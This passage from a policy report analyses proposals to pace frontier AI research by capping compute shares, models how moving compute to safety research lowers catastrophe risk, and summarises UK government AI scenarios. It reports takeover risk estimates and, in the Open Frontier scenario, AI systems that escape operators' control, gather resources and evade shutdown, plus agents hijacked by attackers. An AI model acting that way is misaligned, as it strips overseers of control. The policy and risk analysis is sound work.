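The first of these would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so the simulation treats the 25 percent as if it added another 5 percent to capabilities research. The rule would ban companies from training on customer data and from buying AI-generated data, since either would turn serving customers into a form of research.

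Publication is supposed to spare the regulator from deciding which research counts as safety research. A company that used the published share to improve capabilities would bear the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments, and researchers would then learn less about frontier models from those experiments. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the research seemed useful.

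The alternative rule would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would restrict research little while progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, but much more during a fast takeoff, when the older model would be far behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to hardly restrict anyone. The public would also get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them.

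Readers of the AI Futures Project's post found practical problems with the nine-month rule. One pointed out that it is hard to say when a model's training has ended, and worried that capabilities would build up while researchers had no experience of how well the new models were aligned in real use.

The AI Futures Project simulated the compute shares from the arrival of Automated Coder, using Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median parameters. It charted the projected delays but gave no figures for them in the text. The calculation for a tenfold cut gives a rough idea of their size.

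### Why a sudden cut needs a different equation

The standard version of the AI Futures Model multiplies two stocks, the total training compute a company has ever used (C) and software efficiency (S), to get effective compute (X). This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but it can't represent a sudden cut, because a cut reduces the rate at which a company uses compute and C measures only the total.

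Dividing C by ten would overstate the slowdown. Capability would immediately drop tenfold, as though the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain it on a smaller budget. The company actually keeps the model and can go on improving it.

The analyst could instead leave C alone and let it grow more slowly, but this understates the slowdown. A company has to spend compute on training to benefit from a better algorithm, whereas the equation applies every new algorithm to all the compute in C, including compute the company spent before the algorithm existed. Suppose a company has spent 100 units of training compute, then doubles its software efficiency and spends 10 more. Multiplying the stocks gives 110 × 2 = 220 units of effective compute, although the first 100 units went into models trained with the old methods.

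The modified model counts each unit of compute at the efficiency the company had when it spent that unit. In the example, effective compute is 100 + (10 × 2) = 120. If T is the training compute a company spends per year, effective compute grows by T × S per year. Better software increases only the effective compute added by later training.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

Dividing the yearly gain by the existing level gives the relative growth rate of capability:

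r = T × S / X.

If T falls tenfold, r immediately falls tenfold. But software keeps improving, so each unit of training gradually achieves more, and r recovers until capability grows as fast as software efficiency. The formula below describes the pace after this recovery.

The slowdown factor N is one company's rate of progress divided by another's, measured at moments when their best models are equally capable. The first company keeps its R&D compute constant. The second has had its R&D compute divided by k, with experiments, automated researchers and training all cut in the same proportion, and stays at the lower level.

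Because X is the same for both, the equation for r implies that N equals k multiplied by the ratio of the first company's software efficiency to the second's. The second company's software must therefore be k/N times as efficient as the first's. The second company has less training compute, so it can match the first company's model only with better software.

Software efficiency, S, follows the same equation as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Its growth rate is research effort divided by S^b, and research effort is proportional to compute raised to the power a. (They write a as λ and b as β.) The equation omits the quality of AI researchers because the two companies' models are equally capable. The second company has fewer copies of them, but in the AI Futures Model that matters much less than the shortage of experiment compute.

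The cut thus slows software progress in two ways. It divides research effort by k^a, and it leaves the second company looking for ideas that are harder to find by a factor of (k/N)^b. Once capability grows as fast as software, the product of the two is the slowdown factor:

N = k^a × (k/N)^b.

Multiplying both sides by N^b gives N^(1+b) = k^(a+b), and so

N = k^((a+b)/(1+b)).

If b is very large, N approaches k and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower, because the second company can hardly improve its software enough to compensate for the lost training. If b is zero, N equals k^a and only the loss of research effort matters. With illustrative values of a = 0.4 and b = 1.7, a tenfold cut gives N = 10^0.78, or about 6.

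| Elasticity of research effort to compute (a) | Ideas get harder slowly (b = 0.5) | b = 1.7 | Ideas get harder quickly (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

*Slowdown factor after a tenfold cut in R&D compute.*

Simulations across the full range of the AI Futures Model's parameters gave a median factor of about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The elasticity of research to compute, which is taken from a poll of AI researchers, also matters. Changing the capability level at which the cut happens moves the factor only between about 5.2 and 6, and a cut two years before Automated Coder gives a factor of about 5.

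The dispute over whether AI labour can replace compute in research is less important here than it was for slower growth. Even if research needed no compute (a = 0), the second company would still have to train its models on a tenth of the compute, and with b = 1.7 it would progress about four times more slowly. The slowdown may be larger, because this calculation assumes one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

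The formula also gives rough slowdown factors for the proposed rules. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research.

| Compute for capabilities research | Size of the cut from 64 percent | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent, the November cap | 4.3-fold | 3.1 |
| 10 percent, the August shares with the assumed benefit from safety research | 6.4-fold | 4.2 |
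| 5 percent, the August shares if safety research adds nothing | 12.8-fold | 7.3 |

*Calculated with a = 0.4 and b = 1.7.*

These factors are probably on the high side, because the formula holds R&D compute constant after the cut. A company whose R&D is limited to a percentage of its compute could keep adding chips. If its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, its R&D compute would return to its original level after about 15 months, when 15 percent of the new total would equal 64 percent of the old one. That would still be far less R&D compute than it would have had without the cap.

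### Where the extra time falls

According to the AI Futures Project, the August shares add most of their time at relatively low levels of capability, whereas the project would prefer to add most of it at higher levels. An extra month is worth more late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AIs are more useful for safety research.

N in the formula is nearly the same at every capability level, so the rule stretches each part of the path by about the same factor, and the slow early parts gain the most months. Suppose takeoff would last 18 months, with 12 for the first half of the capability gain and 6 for the second. A slowdown factor of 4 would add 36 months to the first half and 18 to the second. The nine-month rule shifts more of the delay to the second half, because old models are a greater handicap when progress is fast.

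Starting pacing before Automated Coder puts even more of the delay at low capability levels. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about how much aggressive pacing now would help, though all of them favour a moderate trial. The main argument for starting early is that regulators would learn how to enforce the rules, and that a government planning to wait for Automated Coder might change its mind or notice the milestone too late.

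The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a slowdown is most useful in a "critical window", when AI hasn't yet reached a dangerous capability but is close enough for people to study it. A pause that ends before the window doesn't lengthen it and may even shorten it, because chips and algorithms improve during the pause and companies then catch up quickly. He recommends a hard cap on R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs, all of which a government could tighten as the window approached.

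The August shares would leave the same kind of overhang, because companies would own as many chips as before and could move them back to research when the rule ended. If a company raised R&D from 10 percent to 64 percent of its compute overnight, its R&D compute would rise more than sixfold, possibly at the most dangerous stage of takeoff.

### A limit on risk instead of compute

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a limit. Companies could then advance quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these used ten times as much compute.

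The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit by assuming that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that a risk limit could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, it converts the 40 percent into a risk limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month. None of these probabilities comes from the simulation, so the fall from 75 to 40 percent isn't evidence that the rule would work.

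If each of three companies runs a 1 percent risk a month, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, slightly less time than takeoff is assumed to last at full speed. If the rule lengthened takeoff by a year, the limit would have to be about 0.6 percent a month for each company to keep the total at 40 percent. A monthly limit therefore allows more total risk the longer takeoff lasts, unless the regulator lowers it.

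Assessors could not enforce a 1 percent risk limit until they agreed on how to estimate such a risk, and existing reports on AI companies give no such estimates. Companies would also press assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute shares are cruder, but violations are easier to detect.

### A 15 percent cap from January 2027

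By November, the AI Futures Project was much more worried about timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that this AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in July the team had put overall progress at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029.

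Larsen and Dean published their proposal eight days later. Companies would report how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the reports. From January 2027, companies would limit capabilities research to 15 percent. Anything that helps capabilities would count towards the limit, even if it also improves safety. In August, the AI Futures Project had thought that regulators would find it very hard to separate capabilities research from safety research, and relied on publication instead. Larsen and Dean would have AI and human reviewers classify each job, and they admit that the definition has many unclear cases.

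They roughly estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to put a longer-lasting agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's Plan S.

With a slowdown factor of 3.1, a delay of one year implies that the explosion would otherwise have come about six months after the cap began. That fits the forecast for 2027, but the estimate depends heavily on the reference path, because this kind of rule gains less time the nearer takeoff is. Starting the cap a month later would shorten the delay by about two months. If the explosion were two years away, the same cap would delay it by about four years.

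In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that takeoff is so near. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AIs complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's AIs completed with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This evidence is closer to actual research work than METR's tasks are. But it doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. METR's estimate ranges from a modest acceleration to a dramatic one, so both sides are drawing firm conclusions from imprecise measurements.

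A January start also left no time for ordinary legislation. One reader of the August proposals estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years, and doubted that courts would let the president use existing emergency powers. Another replied that Congress had passed bills within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even if Congress acted that quickly, regulators would need auditors and definitions before they could enforce a cap. Larsen and Dean hope that companies will start voluntarily, since verified reports would show each company whether its competitors were keeping to the limit.

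### More compute for customers

Neither the August nor the November rule requires a company to leave its chips idle or stop buying more. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company under a somewhat looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent, while compute for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Non-capabilities research and safeguards against misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. The company could serve customers with about 2.7 times as much compute as before, or 3.7 times as much under the August minimum of 70 percent.

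These rules would cost companies less than a limit on total compute, and they would spread existing AI more widely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has its own version of pacing, which aims for wider use of AI and safer research. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. It would encourage companies to move compute and staff elsewhere only if AI crossed a threshold.

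It is uncertain how much revenue the extra compute would bring, since companies might have to cut prices to find enough customers and their models would improve more slowly. If revenue did rise, companies could buy more chips, and a limit set at a fixed percentage of total compute would then permit more research. An analyst who assumes the same total compute with and without the rule leaves out this effect.

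### The argument over China

An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, and some readers of the August proposals objected that it would give them the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. It concludes that domestic pacing can provide at most about a year of extra time, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

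ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who face less wind because they ride behind a leader. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data that has become cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy.

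The estimate without help is based largely on IFP's work. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, which IFP translates into a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead by training on American models' outputs. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1 and argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

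If American and Chinese companies now use the same share of their compute for research, cutting the American share from 64 to 15 percent would still leave American companies with 3.7 times as much research compute as Chinese companies on IFP's ratio, and 2.1 times as much on Parrack's. If the American lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, IFP's figure of 13 months would shrink to about six. The help China gets from American models, worth 6.5 months today, would eliminate that lead unless the help shrank too.

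ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research compute would eliminate much of the American lead over China, but probably not all of it. The weakest point in this argument is that pacing would slow China only gradually. Chinese companies could keep learning from American models that had already been released, while American companies would lose most of their research compute on the first day. If safeguards have already stopped most copying of American models, as Anthropic's early evidence suggests, the United States starts with a larger effective lead, but pacing does less to slow China.

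The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined foreign government, so racing to build more powerful AI could give it to China almost immediately. A company that slowed capabilities research while improving its security might end up with a larger lead in the AI that matters most. This is plausible only if the company uses the time to improve security, which a compute cap alone doesn't require.

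Export controls may affect the outcome as much as the pacing rule does. In November 2026, the US government began requiring licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to compute equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it can use for the most advanced models. If the US government enforced the rule, the six months of lead it gained could offset much of what the United States would give up by pacing, but ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain.

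## Moving compute into safety research: a model of catastrophe risk

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to reduce the danger. The pacing proposals include simulations of delays, but their risk figures are guesses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also calculates the risk, using a model in which one AI company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The probability of a catastrophe depends on that division.

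If the company moves compute from customers to safety research early enough, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. Capability research keeps its full share of compute, so the move doesn't delay any capabilities. The result depends on how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured.

### How research compute sets the pace

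The shares of compute for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i) add up to one. Capability F rises from 0 at Automated Coder, where the takeoff period begins, to 1 where it ends. It grows at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^(1/2).

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models do research faster.

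With an exponent of 1/2, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its original level. If total compute stayed constant, an 18-month takeoff would last 25.5 months. But the slowed company has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages, so takeoff lasts only about 22 months.

Cutting research compute tenfold slows research by a factor of 3.2 in this model but by a factor of about six in the AI Futures Project's simulations, so Gan may be underestimating how much such cuts delay capability.

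### Two kinds of hazard

In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is its monthly rate, given that it hasn't already happened. Gan divides the hazard into two kinds, following Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

State hazard builds up with each month the company spends at a capability level, because an AI in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. If research slows, total state hazard rises and total step hazard stays the same. A slowdown with no progress on safety would therefore increase the risk.

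Safety knowledge, S, reduces both kinds in the same proportion:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where h is state hazard per month and k is step hazard per unit of capability. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Halving H lowers the probability to 50 percent.

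When safety research gets 5 percent of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard about every eight months. Half of this learning comes from studying the models a company has deployed and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. Doubling that share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 percent speeds it up by half.

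### Where the numbers come from

Several inputs come from an example that the AI Futures Project used to illustrate its limit on risk. Gan chose most of the others.

| Input | Baseline value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | The example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | The example |
| Lower case for that probability | 25 percent | A forecasting group's estimate for AI takeover by 2100 |
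| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40 percent | The figure is from the example, the pause is Gan's assumption |
| Longest delay allowed for any capability | 12 months | The AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, though Anthropic's compute spending grew this fast in the year to mid-2026 |
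| Shares for capability research, safety research and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Assumed |
| Exponent linking compute to the pace of research | 1/2 | Assumed |
| State hazard's share of the total | Half | Assumed |
| Share of hazard in the second half of the capability gain | Three quarters | Assumed |

None of these inputs directly measures what it represents. The AI Futures Project gave its numbers "for the sake of example", and its 40 percent was a guess about what independent risk assessors could achieve. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and solves for the rate of safety learning that would produce that result. The main result therefore depends on a return to safety research that was derived from a guess about a different policy.

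### Less risk on the same dates

Gan limits how much customers may lose. The main limit, called the service budget, is 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. This value grows with the square root of the compute used to serve customers, multiplied by model quality.

| Rule, with capability research always at 50 percent | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
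|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| Constant shares | 14.8 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Two stages | 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5 percent halfway through the capability gain | 51.0 percent |

All three rules use the whole service budget, but the staged ones get more safety from it. Early safety compute takes less service away from customers, because the models are worse and the company has fewer chips. It also protects against nearly all the hazard, which is concentrated at the end of takeoff. At full speed, the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three months. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper with the same setup, puts the monthly hazard at 0.0047 when takeoff begins and 1.20 when it finishes. A rate of 1.20 lasting a full month would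 mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

The result of the two-stage rule can be checked by hand. The company switches after 30 percent of the capability gain, which takes about 12 months because research is slow at first. Until then, a safety share of 25.8 percent makes knowledge grow 1.64 times as fast as it would at full speed. This adds about 0.66 to S and cuts all later hazard by 48 percent. H falls from 1.39 to 0.74, so the probability of catastrophe falls to 52 percent.

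"Early" therefore means the first two thirds of the takeoff period. Customers' share of compute drops from 45 to 24 percent for about a year, whereas the pacing rules would have raised it. The safety share is also higher than companies have promised before. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence.

Because capability research keeps 50 percent of compute throughout, every capability arrives on the same date as at full speed. The slowdown factor is exactly 1, yet cumulative hazard falls by almost half. Judging safety measures only by the delay they cause would miss this reduction.

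Delay can reduce risk further. By assumption, the 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent without any increase in the safety share. But it would take far more from customers than the 11.5 percent budget allows.

### Who should pay for safety compute

The company could also take the extra safety compute from capability research. Capabilities would then advance more slowly, which would give researchers more time to learn before each one arrives but also add months of state hazard. In the baseline, the extra learning has the larger effect, so moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers.

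That point also delays the end of takeoff by 0.11 months, so customers get better models later and wait longer for the compute that capability research releases when takeoff ends. How much they lose by waiting for that compute depends on how much of it they could use.

If customers can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent after takeoff. Delay then loses a lot, and taking safety compute from customers loses less than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use any of it, their share stays at 45 percent, delay loses little, and taking the compute from capability research loses less. The two options lose the same amount when the customer share after takeoff is 63.5 percent.

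The comparison also depends on giving customers the same share of compute after takeoff with and without the rule, and on setting that share sensibly. When Gan returned their share to 45 percent, even though they could use more, the best two-stage rule delayed capability by up to 9.6 months and cut the risk to 38.6 percent. This gain was spurious because the slowed company was giving customers 93 percent of its compute late in takeoff. Customers lost much of that compute when takeoff ended, so delay seemed to make up for the losses it caused.

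Several assumptions can reverse the answer. The table gives the values at which customers' ability to use the freed compute no longer matters.

| Assumption | Baseline | Customers should always pay | Capability research should always pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share at full speed | 50 percent | Below 42 percent | Above 64 percent |
| Exponent linking compute to the pace of research | 0.5 | Above 0.85 | Below 0.31 |
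| Exponent linking compute to the value of services | 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.25 |

The evidence is mixed on whether to take compute from customers or from research. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, a tenfold cut in compute causes a sixfold slowdown, which corresponds to a pace exponent of about 0.78 and favours taking compute from customers. But in Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests a research share above 64 percent, which favours taking compute from research, although the 73 percent includes free users. Studies of demand for AI services also favour taking compute from research. They find that sales grow only about in proportion to price cuts, which in this model means that extra compute soon adds little value for customers. The demand estimates are short-run, however, and customers may find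 more uses for cheap AI over time.

The size of the service budget matters too. The next table compares the best twelve-stage rules and shows in brackets the longest delay to any capability.

| Service budget | Customers pay for everything | Research may also pay, and customers can use all the freed compute | Research may also pay, and customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 51.0 percent (no delay) | 51.0 percent (under a day) | 50.1 percent (0.5 months) |
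| 34.5 percent | 36.0 percent (no delay) | 33.9 percent (1.0 months) | 28.2 percent (2.3 months) |
| 69.1 percent | 30.0 percent (no delay) | 21.1 percent (2.8 months) | 14.5 percent (5.1 months) |

Slowing research adds almost nothing when the budget is small, but when the budget is large, taking still more compute from customers becomes expensive, and a few months of delay cut the remaining risk by up to half. Most of the cut to research comes at the start of takeoff, because an early delay gives knowledge more time to build up before each later capability arrives.

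A regulator who believed the 75 percent figure would have little reason to stop at 11.5 percent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even without counting future generations. The rules in Gan's model cut risk by at least 24 percentage points, though losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. A company can avoid slowing the frontier at all, but that is best only if society will give up fairly little for safety.

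### If safety research achieves less

The return to safety research is the model's weakest input. In the main case, a 12-month pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 40 percent. If the pause would reduce it only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded rule would leave the risk at 58 percent, and if the pause would reduce it to 30 percent, the rule would leave it at 43 percent.

Gan also runs a harsher test, which cuts the rate of safety learning to a quarter of its baseline but keeps the underlying danger of each capability level fixed. The risk at full speed then rises to 98 percent, because even that path relied on safety knowledge. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 97 percent. If the learning rate falls below about a sixth of the baseline, slowing research is no longer better than taking compute from customers, because the extra months of exposure add more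 risk than the extra learning removes. If safety research achieved nothing, moving compute into it from capability research would raise the risk.

The regulator can choose a good rule without knowing the rate of safety learning. Gan tests fixed shares under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In each of the ten cases where the research doesn't also advance capability, one rule chosen in advance comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed shares for that case. In these cases, a rule reduces customers' service by the same amount however well the research works, so the regulator knows in advance which rules fit the service budget. Gan finds that those rules rank in nearly the same order each time. But the regulator would still need to know the rate of learning to judge whether the best rule was safe enough.

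The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with takeoff, because expert-level AIs still under human control could help align their successors. If the state hazard continues after takeoff at a quarter of its final rate, the risk is 96 percent at full speed and 85 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent. If it continues at the full rate, the risk exceeds 99 percent in both cases. The choice between customers and research barely changes, but neither option would then make takeoff acceptably safe.

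Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of compute used for capability research, the same ratio that the AI Futures Project assumed in August. With a safety share of 25.8 percent, capability would grow about 4 percent faster than at full speed. Under the fixed 14.5 percent share, the risk rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But a regulator who knew about the effect could reduce the risk to about 53 percent, because faster progress makes up for some of what customers lose and allows more safety research.

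This test assumes that everyone labels safety research correctly, even when it has side effects. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would speed up without learning anything about safety. Auditors would have to check for this, but they don't have a rule to enforce yet. As Gan notes, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't set a minimum amount of compute for safety research.

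### Competing companies

Gan's model has only one company. The 12-month limit on delay stands in for competitors, who never react to what the company does. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan divides the incentive to race into impatience for future rewards, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest to finish first.

Two firms choose how fast to advance in the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk continues even if they pause. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If both race, profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep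 pace with safety, they grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. Starting level with safety, the firms are therefore better off pacing together when the effective hazard of racing is greater than

(1 − g)(α − β).

If racing would increase profits by 10 percent a year and pacing by 5 percent, pacing is better once the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. The firms may still race, because neither wants to hold back while the other moves ahead. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond only to current capability and safety. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing still is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models before releasing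 them, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

Firms in this model can't put more resources into safety, so they can reduce risk only by slowing down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets each firm decide once how to split its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk rises. With enough firms, they race even though they expect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

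The case for limiting compute depends partly on how many firms are competing. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they spend some of the increase on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public AI project can sometimes help. A firm can also benefit from credibly promising to go slower, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry.

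Neither model with competing firms lets a firm move compute from serving customers to safety research. Gan's model does, and a company that did this would keep its place in the race. But it would probably lose revenue, and its competitors could spend theirs on more chips. In Gan's model, the company's total compute grows at the same rate whatever it earns, so the model leaves out this effect.

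## Scenario sets in words: government and institute studies

Gan's model does not include elections, stock market crashes or public backlash. Governments and research institutes account for such events by writing sets of short scenarios. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, how widely people use it and how governments respond, and they describe each result mostly in words.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios to test policies against. They follow three trajectories for AI capability. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

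### Three trajectories and six axes

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes.

| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
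| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

*Scores from the scenario texts. A few differ by about a point in the charts or an annex.*

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means much better AI than in 2026. A security score of 5 means AI does what its operators intend, stays under human control and causes less harm when criminals use it. The security score therefore reflects the results of safety measures rather than which measures are in place.

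Adoption combines how widely people use AI with how much autonomy they give it. At a score of 1, people and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and under tight limits. At 5, AI is part of most business and daily life and can do a great deal without asking permission. The office compares the pace of adoption in Slow Burn to electrification in the early twentieth century, in Open Frontier to the internet, and in Augmented Growth to smartphones in the 2010s. In the other two scenarios, AI spreads at an unprecedented pace. About half of businesses use AI in Augmented Growth, roughly double the British share in 2026.

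No scenario combines high capability with low adoption, because the office generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable and reliable. It acknowledges that the combination is possible, for example if few people have access to the best models. The omission matters for safety policy because some proposed measures would restrict the release of models but not their development.

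The office leaves out anything the UK government might do, so each scenario is a reference path for British policy, and officials who use it have to work out how UK measures would change it. The scenarios do include safety measures by other countries. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents, while Transformation Economy has no comparable agreement. Cooperation scores 5 in the first and 1 in the second, but the security scores are close, at 5 and 4, because technical research makes AI fairly safe in both. International standards therefore seem to add little to security, although other differences between the two scenarios could be hiding a larger effect.

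### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI's abilities in nearly the same words. In both, AI writes almost all code and handles well-defined tasks like a competent assistant, but people remain better at open-ended work.

In Slow Burn, legal liability, public opposition and doubts about reliability lead organisations to limit what AI may do on its own. Agents sometimes delete emails or fall under an attacker's control, and hostile states use AI to sway voters, but cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. AI adds little to economic growth and replaces mainly junior staff.

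In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best closed ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply and give them more autonomy, which brings faster growth and more layoffs. Attackers also benefit because they can remove the models' safeguards. AI carries out weeks-long hacking campaigns, and some systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

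The comparison makes it plausible that AI of the same capability could do very different amounts of harm, so a limit on capability might not be enough. It doesn't show how much of that difference comes from security measures, because the scenarios differ on every axis except capability. Even the slowdown in progress has different causes. Progress slows in Slow Burn because of limited compute, poor data and the limits of current AI designs, and in Open Frontier because a geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supplies. Investment cuts hold back safety research in both scenarios, so higher spending on safety doesn't explain why Slow Burn is safer.

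Low adoption may explain part of the difference, because AI that can do little without permission has fewer chances to cause damage. But the Government Office for Science expects organisations to give secure AI more autonomy, which would increase adoption and job losses. A safety measure could therefore reduce adoption by restricting AI or increase it by making AI more trustworthy, and the office doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

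CFG considered a similar factor, whether more than a billion people use AI every week, but dropped it. It reasoned that the number of users depends mostly on AI's capabilities, competition between developers and whether safeguards work. Open Frontier partly supports this view, since cheap models drive adoption there. In Slow Burn, however, law and public opinion also hold back adoption, and these can differ between countries that have the same AI, which is a good reason to keep adoption as a separate axis.

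### One agreement with two endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, which differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several lead it. Each scenario has two endings.

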